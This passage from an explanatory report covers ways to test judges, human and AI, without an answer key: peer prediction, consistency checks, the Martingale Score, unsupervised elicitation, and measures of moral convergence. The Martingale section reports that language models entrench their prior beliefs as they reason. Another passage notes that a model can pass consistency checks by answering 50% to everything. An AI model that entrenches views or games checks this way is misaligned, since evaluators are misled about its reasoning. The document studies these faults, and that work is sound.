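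A scheme with a fixed number of questions needs at least four. With three or fewer, any scheme that meets the requirements always pays zero on average. With four or five yes-or-no questions, exactly one scheme works, apart from rescaled versions of it, and with six or more, others work too. If the organiser can stop asking at a random point, an average of fewer than three questions is enough.

The computer scientist Yuqing Kong devised the four-question scheme, which is easy to do by hand. Two people answer the same four questions, which the organiser divides into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if the two people agree on both questions and say yes to one and no to the other. It scores −1 if they disagree on both and each says yes once. Otherwise it scores zero. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. Someone who says yes to everything to save effort always gets zero.

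Four questions are the minimum for getting the incentives right on average, but a payment that can only be −1, 0 or 1 depends heavily on luck. Aznag and colleagues show how adding questions makes the payment steadier. Their result also assumes that the questions are independent examples of the same kind, and that each person treats them all the same way. Four questions about pairs of patients from one waiting list might meet these assumptions, but a set with one question about organ donors, one about eating meat and two about lying probably would not.

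Even with suitable cases, a person who reversed all her answers would earn the same payment. Every +1 would become −1 and every −1 would become +1, so the product would stay the same. Two doctors who always choose the patient with the weaker claim would earn as much as two who always choose the patient with the stronger one.

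## Checking consistency and changes of mind

Consistency tests compare a person's answers with each other, rather than with other people's answers as peer prediction does, so they need only one respondent and no answer key. They check whether the answers fit together, or whether they stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the question changes. A related test looks at how answers change as people think.

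### Answers that contradict each other

The probabilities someone gives to a claim and to its negation should add up to one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine an AI model that gives Donald Trump a 50% chance of becoming president and somebody else a 70% chance. We can tell before the election that at least one of these numbers is wrong, because they add up to 120%.

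Someone who made this mistake could lose money by betting. If she believed both numbers, she should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Trump wins, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else does. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1, whoever won. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends tests based on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which states that a set of probabilities is free of Dutch books if and only if they could all belong to one probability distribution. If a model passes, the tested answers therefore satisfy every requirement of probability theory.

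Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks of this kind on AI forecasters from 2024. For example, rewording a question should not change the answer, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. Newer models do better, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a near-perfect result on negation for GPT-5.

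The 2024 study also compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that models that contradicted themselves more also forecast worse:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |

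The conditional check tests whether the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Models' scores on this check predicted their accuracy well on both sets of questions, while scores on the negation check predicted it on only one. Few models were tested, and part of the correlation probably exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

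Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent with each other. It improved on the consistency checks it was adjusting for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or make more accurate forecasts. Similarly, training on one measure of truth-seeking often fails to improve another. Andrews cites an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of events also reduced its contradictions. Contradictions therefore seem to be more a symptom of bad forecasting than a cause of it. A model can also easily avoid them without forecasting, since answering 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and rewording.

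### Contradictions about organ donors

For moral questions, a tester has to write the negation carefully. Someone who thinks that hospitals may choose either policy will reject both "registered donors should get priority" and "registered donors should not get priority", so the second claim is not the negation of the first. The proper negation is "it is not the case that registered donors should get priority". Vague claims need similar care. A judge who accepts supervaluationism can consistently deny both that a borderline outfit is definitely a suit and that it definitely isn't one.

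Nobody can settle a bet on whether priority is fair, so a Dutch book is only an illustration here. Some people who think moral claims express attitudes will also refuse to give such claims a probability. A tester can still look for contradictions in their choices. Andrews describes such tests, which check whether a set of choices could come from a single ranking of the options.

Suppose a committee compares patients two at a time. It picks Ana over Ben because she is a registered donor, Ben over Carla because he is sicker, and Carla over Ana because she has waited longer. If all three then need the same kidney, the committee can't pick anyone without passing over a patient it preferred to that person. These conflicting preferences are a problem for the committee whether or not moral claims can be true.

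Andrews suggests giving an AI model one role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. If a model answers first as a transplant surgeon and then as a patient's lawyer, its answers may contradict each other only because it played both roles well.

### The same cases in a different order

Moral judgments shouldn't depend on which case a person reads first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers to see whether trained people avoid this mistake. If anyone could be the "superjudges" Irving and Askell hoped to find, philosophers would be obvious candidates for moral questions.

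In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups saw hypothetical cases. The cases involved disputed moral questions, such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The order changed people's judgments by a similar amount in all three groups. It also substantially affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

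The philosophers may have had a good reason to judge the second case differently after reading the first, since one case can remind people of a consideration that matters for the next. But this doesn't explain the result about principles well, because by then people in both orders had read the same cases and had the same reminders.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) added a test of framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. They used a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One version describes a programme as saving 200 of them, and another describes the same result as 400 deaths. They also used the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five.

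Philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those among other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it, did not reduce the effects. An earlier draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, reports that expertise on the issues in question did not reduce them either. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

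These results count against using philosophers' verdicts as an answer key, because a tester can't assume that training and time to think will remove the influence of order. Philosophers may still be good at other things a judge has to do, such as spotting an invalid argument.

Debates are easy to check for the same problem. Suppose 500 judges hear the supporter of priority for organ donors first and another 500 hear the critic first, with the same arguments in both versions. If 58% of the first group and 44% of the second favour priority, the gap is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. The order of speakers decided the answer for roughly one judge in seven. The true share could be higher, because some judges may favour whoever speaks first and others whoever speaks last, and these effects would partly cancel out.

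### Predictable changes of mind

People often want judges to change their answers, since a debate that changed nobody's mind would be pointless. But changes that a tester could have predicted can be a sign of a fault.

Suppose a woman is 70% confident that a priority rule would increase donation, and she is about to read a new study. She might think the study is equally likely to leave her 90% or 50% confident, which averages to 70%. If she expected to be 80% confident on average after reading it, she would already have reason to be 80% confident. Someone who reasons according to probability theory can expect to change her mind, but she can't expect her confidence to rise or fall on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

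He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the idea into a measurement. They record how confident a reasoner is before and after thinking about many different questions. Then they fit a straight line that predicts the change in confidence from the starting confidence:

change = a + M × starting confidence

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. A positive score means the reasoner tends to move further towards the side it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

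Here is an example with four questions:

| Starting confidence | Final confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.10 |

The average starting confidence is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Multiplying each change by its starting confidence minus 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.07. Dividing that by the sum of the squared differences from 0.5, which is 0.20, gives the slope. This is the score, 0.35, so for every ten points of extra starting confidence, this reasoner moves another 3.5 points in the same direction.

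### What the Martingale Score found

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all from 2024 and early 2025. The models answered forecasting questions, decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and considered opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Another AI model, usually GPT-4o, read their reasoning step by step and estimated how likely the claim seemed at each point.

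In chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking before it answers, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.103 on the value-laden questions from Reddit, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.037 on forecasts. These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect may add up over a long answer. Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion made little difference. The three negative scores were all for paper reviews with instructions to argue *only* for the model's existing belief. This seems inconsistent with the idea that a higher score always means more stubborn reasoning.

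The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, and conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. But the averages of their published scores differ by subject:

| Subject | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper reviews | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Debate did better on the forecasts and opinions but worse on the reviews. It also produced smaller changes in confidence. This matters for interpreting the lower scores, because a reasoner that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero. A tester should therefore report the average size of the changes alongside the slope.

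Forecasts were less accurate when the score was further from zero. Chain-of-thought setups with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which is the result of always answering 50%. Setups with a score around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The study did not establish the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because conference decisions are a noisy measure of quality. The Reddit opinions had no answer key, so nobody could check the link there. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, while the highest chain-of-thought scores come from value-laden questions.

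### Three ways to misread the slope

Errors in measuring the starting confidence push the score down. If the measurement happens to be too high, the later change will look too negative, and if it is too low, the change will look too positive. With true starting confidences that have variance V, measurement errors that have variance E, and a true slope of s, the measured slope is about

(s × V − E) / (V + E)

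In the four-question example, V is 0.05 and s is 0.35. Measurement errors of about ten percentage points would make E equal to 0.01 and lower the score to 0.125. With the same errors, a perfectly rational reasoner would score −0.17. Such errors can't explain why nearly all the chain-of-thought scores were positive, but they could hide real entrenchment.

A positive score can also come from underconfident first answers. Suppose a forecaster says 60% when she should say 80%, and 40% when she should say 20%, then corrects herself after thinking. Her score is positive because her changes are predictable, even though thinking improved her forecasts. Researchers can test for this in forecasting by checking whether accuracy improved, but they can't do that on a moral question. If a model becomes more confident about organ donors as it reasons, it might be correcting an underconfident first answer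 or gaining confidence without good reason.

Finally, the test needs many questions, because a single question can produce a nonzero slope even with a hundred judges who all reason perfectly. Suppose the judges give their confidence before and after a debate about organ donors, and the debate reveals a fact that is four times as likely if a priority rule works as if it doesn't. By the rules of probability, a judge who started at 30% should move to 63%, and one who started at 80% should move to 94%. The judge who started lower moves further, so a line fitted to these two judges' answers has a slope of about −0.38. Over many questions, the evidence sometimes favours yes and sometimes no, so such effects should cancel out.

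### Answers that predict each other

For logical checks, a tester has to know how the questions are related. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let an AI model find the connections itself. Their measure, mutual predictability, asks how well the model can guess each answer when it sees all the others. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, then searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of

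α × (the sum over all labels of ln P(this label, given all the others)) − the number of contradictions

where P is the model's own probability and α sets how much predictability counts.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims about harmlessness. Two compare lying with honesty, in opposite directions, and the other two compare writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check it. One natural labelling calls honesty and correct code the more harmless options. If the model gives each of these labels a 90% probability after seeing the other three, the logs of these probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. Labelling honesty and cheating as the more harmless options involves no contradiction, but each label is harder to predict from the others. If each gets a 30% probability, the sum is −4.82.

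Reversing all four labels, so that lying and cheating are labeled harmless, would also avoid contradiction. The method selects the natural version only because the model has already learned some idea of what "harmless" means from human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this point theoretically, proving that methods of this family succeed when the model's starting assumptions are already a good approximation to whatever produced the data.

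ICM starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves, and occasionally keeps a worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers trained models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on existing ones:

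| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so ICM can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. But it can't find a standard that the model wouldn't produce on its own. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

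Later work makes the results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing a model examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. This suggests that the models mostly needed to see what the task looked like. The team also tried to reproduce ICM's results on the task about helpful replies. Accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the program had finished labelling.

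They also found a possible leak in the test on misconceptions. The program assumed that certain answers to a question were either all true or all false, and this grouping came from the answer key. If the model recognized one answer in a group as absurd, it could infer that the others were false too.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. ICM's labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time for all four models on a sample from a collection of everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On another collection, one small model improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are.

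The answer keys came from members of the public, and the creators of the second collection had removed ambiguous cases. The experiment therefore shows that ICM can recover moral opinions that most people share. There is no such shared opinion on priority for organ donors, and removing ambiguous cases would remove that question.

### Three stress tests

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well such methods work on less convenient data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is slow. In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, sees its own labels, and labels the examples again. They also tested methods that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates a claim from its denial, and methods that learn from easy questions with known answers.

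The first test added a feature that might be more salient to a model than truth. Each maths problem came with two solutions and a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

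Political leaning was an even stronger distraction. When tested on whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A tester who ran such a method on arguments about organ donors might get neat, predictable labels that actually sorted the arguments by politics.

Next, the researchers varied how many of the training examples were correct. On maths, some methods did significantly worse when every example was correct but, surprisingly, did as well as usual or better when every example was wrong. Most methods did poorly at picking out malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones.

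The last test mixed maths solutions with political value claims. A good method should give very high or very low scores to the maths and middling scores to the value claims. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. That share would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of claim the same way, and close to 100% if it was confident only about maths. Every method without access to the true labels stayed below 60%. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

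Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. The models were small and dated from 2024, and mixing maths with politics is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. But the last test is a fair warning about contested questions, because nothing in the methods' results showed that they had moved beyond subjects with checkable answers, and nobody would have noticed without labels.

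### Coherent and false

Beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be false. *Beyond Calibration* describes a system that must choose one of three labels for each item. If it always gives each label a probability of 1/3, and the negation of each label 2/3, it passes every check in the study even though its answers provide no information about the items.

More informative beliefs can have the same problem. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a hypothetical chatbot from 1543 that has learned from vast amounts of church writing. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The chatbot's views on scripture, physics and the heavens might predict each other very well, but the true answer would conflict with them.

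Shulman's plan gives no way to choose between two AI systems that reason equally well but start from different judgments about organ donors. Consistency tests don't either, because each system can apply its own principle to every case without contradiction.

Inconsistency shows that something is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts one event at 40% and another at 50%, although the second can't happen without the first. The tester knows that at least one forecast is wrong before knowing either outcome. Inconsistency is also a problem for people who reject moral realism, because a hospital with one kidney can't act on two contradictory rules about who gets it, even if neither rule is true or false.

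But a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Moving both forecasts to 45% would remove the contradiction, though it would make the first forecast worse if the right figures were 40% and 20%. The 2026 paper recommends looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast instead of just averaging them.

The same choice comes up in ethics, and consistency can be the wrong goal. A slave owner who believed that all people are equal could have resolved the contradiction by freeing his slaves or by giving up his belief in equality. So if a debate removes a contradiction from someone's views about organ donors, the tester still has to find out which belief she gave up, and why.

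## Ways to define and measure convergence on a moral question

Consistency tests look at one person's answers. When people disagree about a moral question, a tester may also want to know whether a method brings them closer together. Convergence, meaning the movement of different people's or AI systems' views towards each other, can take at least eight forms. They run roughly from the easiest to achieve to the hardest:

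| What convergence could mean | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| A larger majority | Share of people who give the most common answer |
| A smaller spread of views | Standard deviation of their ratings |
| Agreement on what to do, for different reasons | Share who choose the same option, with a separate count of their reasons |
| Agreement on reasons | Correlation between people's rankings of the considerations |
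| Agreement on what the dispute is about | Share whose rankings of the options fit a single line |
| Agreement that survives new arguments | Share who keep their answer after hearing new objections |
| Agreement from different starting points | Final gap between groups that began far apart |
| Agreement under ideal conditions | No direct measure |

### Majorities and spread

Suppose ten people rate how much donor registration should count when hospitals allocate organs, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (registered donors always come first). Five say 2 and five say 8. Here are three ways their ratings might look after a debate:

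| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | five 2s, five 8s | eight 8s, two 0s | five 4s, five 6s | ten 5s |
| Share giving the most common rating | 50% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average gap between two people | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0 |

In outcome A, the largest group has grown from 50% to 80%, but the standard deviation has gone up. The average rating is now 6.4, so eight people are 1.6 points away from it and two are 6.4 points away. The standard deviation is √((8 × 1.6² + 2 × 6.4²) / 10) = 3.2. Squaring the distances gives the two holdouts a lot of weight. The average gap between two people, which involves no squaring, falls, so two measures of spread can conflict.

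Outcome B has a much smaller spread, but if the decision depends on whether registration deserves a rating above 5, the group is still evenly split.

Outcome C does best on every measure, even though nobody started out believing that 5 was right. If the people who said 2 thought medical need was nearly all that mattered, and the people who said 8 thought society owed organs to those who had offered theirs, neither principle may support a 5. The two groups may have split the difference just to end the discussion.

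### The same decision for different reasons

People can agree on a decision and disagree about why it is right. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine. Sunstein is mainly interested in judges, who have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different basic values. They can often agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation without addressing the deeper theory.

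He also applies the term to agreement on a principle without agreement on cases, as when everyone thinks murder is wrong but people disagree about abortion. This kind of agreement is easy to mistake for progress. If a debate got everyone to accept that organs should go to the patients with the strongest claim, it would have achieved almost nothing, because both sides of the organ-donor dispute probably believed that already.

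Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe a real case, a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia:

| Group | Cares most about | Believes the road will | Wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Help the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harm the environment | Close it |
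| Optimists | The environment, but also the community | Help the environment | Keep it |

The pragmatists and optimists want the same outcome for different reasons. The optimists and preservationists prioritize the same value but want opposite outcomes because they disagree about the road's effects.

An agreement like the one between pragmatists and optimists can break down when new evidence comes in. If a study showed that the road was damaging the rainforest, the optimists would have a reason to switch sides and the pragmatists might not. Similarly, supporters of priority for organ donors would split if they learned that the rule produced no extra donors.

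To detect whether people support the same rule for different reasons, a tester can ask them to choose a rule and write down their main reason, then have independent raters sort the reasons into categories. Suppose 90 out of 100 people accept priority as a tie-breaker, 50 because they expect it to bring in more donors and 40 because they think it is fair to those who offered to donate. Agreement on the rule is 90%, but two supporters picked at random have about a 50% chance of giving the same reason.

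### Overlapping consensus and truces

The philosopher John Rawls also thought that people could agree for different reasons, but he was concerned with the basic principles of a constitutional democracy, not with particular decisions. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, defines an overlapping consensus as one in which people with opposing religious and moral outlooks accept the same principles of justice, each on moral grounds. In his example, one party has a religious faith that supports toleration, another holds a liberal moral theory such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third accepts the political principles without basing them on any wider theory.

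Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. His test is whether people would still support the principles if their own side became dominant. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants thought that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Toleration between them would have been a truce, because either side would have abandoned it after becoming dominant.

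A tester can use the same idea on a smaller scale when everyone accepts the tie-breaker after a debate. She can ask both sides whether they would keep it if they had the votes to get what they wanted, which for the critics is abolishing priority altogether and for the strongest supporters is putting registered donors ahead of sicker patients. If both groups say no, they have reached a truce.

Lasting agreement doesn't prove that people agree for moral reasons, though. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* uses formal models of democracy to argue, against Rawls, that self-interest can also keep a consensus stable.

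Political philosophers sometimes use "convergence" in a narrower sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, "convergence" theorists accept that a law can be justified to different people by different reasons, while "consensus" theorists require reasons that people share or can at least assess by common standards.

### Agreement on reasons

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) studied 19 forums in which people met to discuss a public issue. Participants typically sorted 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranked a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sortings and the correlation between the two policy rankings. The average correlation between sortings, taken over all pairs, is a simple measure of agreement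 on reasons.

One forum was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track. Before the discussion, the jurors agreed fairly well about the considerations, but their policy choices did not reflect this agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors, and by the end seven wanted to close the road.

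The study's Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely people's agreement on considerations matches their agreement on policies. If two people's sortings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.2, they are (0.8 − 0.2) / √2 = 0.42 away from a perfect match. If both correlations are 0.1, the match is perfect, even though the two people agree on hardly anything. Niemeyer and colleagues therefore stress that the index doesn't measure consensus. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and from −0.07 to 0.49 in the Bloomfield jury.

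A tester can use the index to check whether people's disagreement about organ donors comes from weighing the considerations differently. If it doesn't, they may have misunderstood the policies or be following their political side.

### Agreement on what the dispute is about

People who want opposite things can still agree on what they are arguing about. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus. It can mean accepting the other side's values as legitimate, accepting its factual beliefs as reasonable, or agreeing on which options are available and how to compare them.

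They give the example of a long series of meetings on HIV prevention in Colorado between gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue instead of a moral one, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. Neither side changed its values, but they eventually signed an agreement that prevention methods should suit people with a range of moral perspectives. The agreement included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still disliked.

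The Colorado group reached meta-consensus without agreeing on reasons, but the reverse can also happen. Two doctors might accept the same reasons for and against priority, but one might compare rules by how many lives they save and the other by how they treat people who never registered. So meta-consensus is different from agreement on reasons, and isn't always harder to reach.

Researchers usually measure it by checking whether people's preferences are single-peaked. Take three rules for organ donors and put them in order from least priority to most:

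- no priority
- priority as a tie-breaker
- priority even over sicker patients

A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if she has a favourite and likes the other rules less the further they are from it. For example, if her favourite is no priority, she must rank the tie-breaker second for her preferences to be single-peaked. They are not single-peaked if her favourite is strong priority but she prefers no priority to a tie-breaker.

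List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, use the score

S = m / n

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit some single line. Suppose half of a committee wants no priority, half wants strong priority, and everyone puts the tie-breaker second. S is 1, the highest possible score, although the committee is evenly split between the two extremes.

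A high score makes voting work better. Suppose a third of the committee ranks the rules no priority, tie-breaker, strong priority, another third ranks them tie-breaker, strong priority, no priority, and the last third ranks them strong priority, no priority, tie-breaker. Two-thirds then prefer no priority to the tie-breaker, two-thirds prefer the tie-breaker to strong priority, and two-thirds prefer strong priority to no priority. Whichever rule the committee picks, a majority would rather have another one. The economist Duncan Black proved that this can't happen when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences. If the voters line up in order of their favourite rules, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

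List and colleagues tested whether discussion raises S. They used 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls, events at which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue and questioning experts. S rose by 0.101 on average. They also measured agreement on first choices by squaring the share of people who ranked each option first and adding up the squares. This figure fell by 0.046 on average. After a typical weekend, people agreed less about which option was best but were closer to agreeing about how the options lined up.

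S rose by 0.134 on average for the ten issues that had received less public attention, such as how Texas utilities should generate electricity. It barely changed for the three prominent issues (the Australian republic, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven). The rise was also larger among participants who knew more by the end (0.147, compared with 0.052 among the rest), which suggests that learning contributed to it.

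With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of any group will fit some line, so a score of 0.70 means very little. With four options the minimum is one-third. Researchers also pick the line after seeing the rankings, choosing whichever fits the most people. The best-fitting line changed between the start and end of the weekend on eight of the 13 issues. A tester who wants to show that people agree to compare rules by how much priority they give should therefore name that line before collecting the rankings.

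Rankings can also fit a line even when people don't think about the issue in the same way, as List (2002) acknowledges in *Two Concepts of Agreement*. For example, people may copy the rankings of politicians they trust. For real meta-agreement of this kind, people must choose the same dimension, put the options in the same order along it, and then rank them by their distance from a favourite. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that this may be harder to achieve than agreement on the answer, and that it leaves less room for different outlooks.

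### Agreement that lasts, and agreement from different starting points

A group may agree only because nobody has raised a good objection yet. Suppose a committee agrees that the organ-donor dispute is about need versus reciprocity. Then somebody points out that registration campaigns never reach some patients, and half the members decide that the dispute is about equal access to the register instead.

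According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Gaus held that a reason can justify a law only if it holds up under sustained criticism and new information. A tester can apply a similar standard to an agreement by collecting new objections from people who reject it and presenting them to its supporters in rounds. If 90 out of 100 people support a tie-breaker at first, and 81 of those 90 still do after three rounds, the agreement has kept 90% of its supporters.

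Stubborn people will also pass this test, so the tester can include some questions with known answers that the group initially gets wrong, and check whether good objections change people's minds on those questions.

An agreement might also survive every objection because everyone in the group shares a background. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre observed that ethicists who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on practical questions. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that he was mainly talking about Western ethicists, most of them liberals of some kind, whose differences are small compared with those found across the world.

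A tester can check for agreement from different starting points by recruiting people whose ratings begin far apart and comparing their final ratings. If supporters of priority start with an average rating of 8 and critics with 2, and they finish at 6.5 and 5.5, the gap has shrunk from six points to one. The tester should also recruit people from different moral and religious traditions, since people who give opposite ratings can easily share a tradition.

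Even this can fall short of agreement under ideal conditions. The two groups might converge because both read a report that wrongly claimed a priority rule had doubled the number of donors. They might move apart again if they learned the truth.

### Agreement under ideal conditions

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith connects moral reasons with what people would want if they were fully rational, which means roughly that they have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. He argues that when we say there is a reason to do something, we assume that all fully rational agents would converge on wanting it done in those circumstances. On his view, if they wouldn't converge, there are no such reasons.

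In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a related standard as a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed, and elsewhere it would try to keep people's options open.

Smith's standard covers every possible rational agent, while Yudkowsky's covers only humans. If all humans would end up favouring priority for organ donors but equally rational aliens would not, that would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Smith's. Yudkowsky's proposal also allows the system to act on partial agreement. If people's wishes agreed about preventing painful deaths but not about organ donors, the system could still act to prevent painful deaths. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*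 says one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

Nobody can observe people under such conditions, but a tester can improve the conditions step by step, for example by correcting factual mistakes and giving people more time, and check after each step whether their views have moved closer together. A trend over a few steps is weak evidence about where people would end up, because views that converge at first may diverge later.

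### Choosing a definition in advance

A tester should choose her definition of convergence, and the result that would count as success, before seeing any data. In outcome A above, someone who hopes that debate works could truthfully report that the largest group grew from 50% to 80%, while a critic could just as truthfully report that the standard deviation rose.

Trying many measures also makes it more likely that at least one will show convergence by luck. If each of eight independent measures had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower, but still above 5%.

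The threshold matters for the same reason. A result of 80% is a success if the tester required 75% and a failure if she required 85%. She also needs enough people. In outcome A, only three people switched sides. If each switch had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The best definition of convergence depends on what the agreement is for. A hospital choosing an allocation rule mainly needs people to agree on what to do, even if their reasons differ. If the rule has to last, the hospital should also ask whether each side would keep it after gaining the upper hand. If people can't agree on one of several options, single-peaked preferences at least let them choose by majority vote without a cycle in which every option loses to another.

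A developer training an AI system needs people to agree on reasons as well as answers, because the system will meet cases that nobody labelled. Suppose two groups favour giving registered donors priority, and they give the same answer for every pair of patients in the training data. One group wants to reward people who offered to donate, and the other wants to attract new donors. Then the system meets a patient who registered abroad before moving to the country. The first group may want to give her priority, while the second has less reason to, since rewarding her may attract no local donors. The shared labels don't settle which answer the system should give. The developer should also check that any agreement on reasons survives new arguments and unfamiliar cases.

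Someone who claims moral knowledge needs the most demanding kinds of agreement, and whether even those are evidence of truth is a separate question. A unanimous vote by a transplant committee whose members all trained at the same hospital may be enough to adopt a priority rule. But before treating the vote as a moral discovery, a tester would need to know whether people from different traditions who had heard the best objections came to the same view.

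## What moral convergence would show

Suppose 100 people from several moral and religious traditions hear the best objections from every side, and 90 of them conclude that registered organ donors should get priority as a tie-breaker. Philosophers disagree about whether those people have discovered anything, because they disagree about what moral claims are. They also disagree about what it would mean if careful people never agreed.

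### Agreement as evidence

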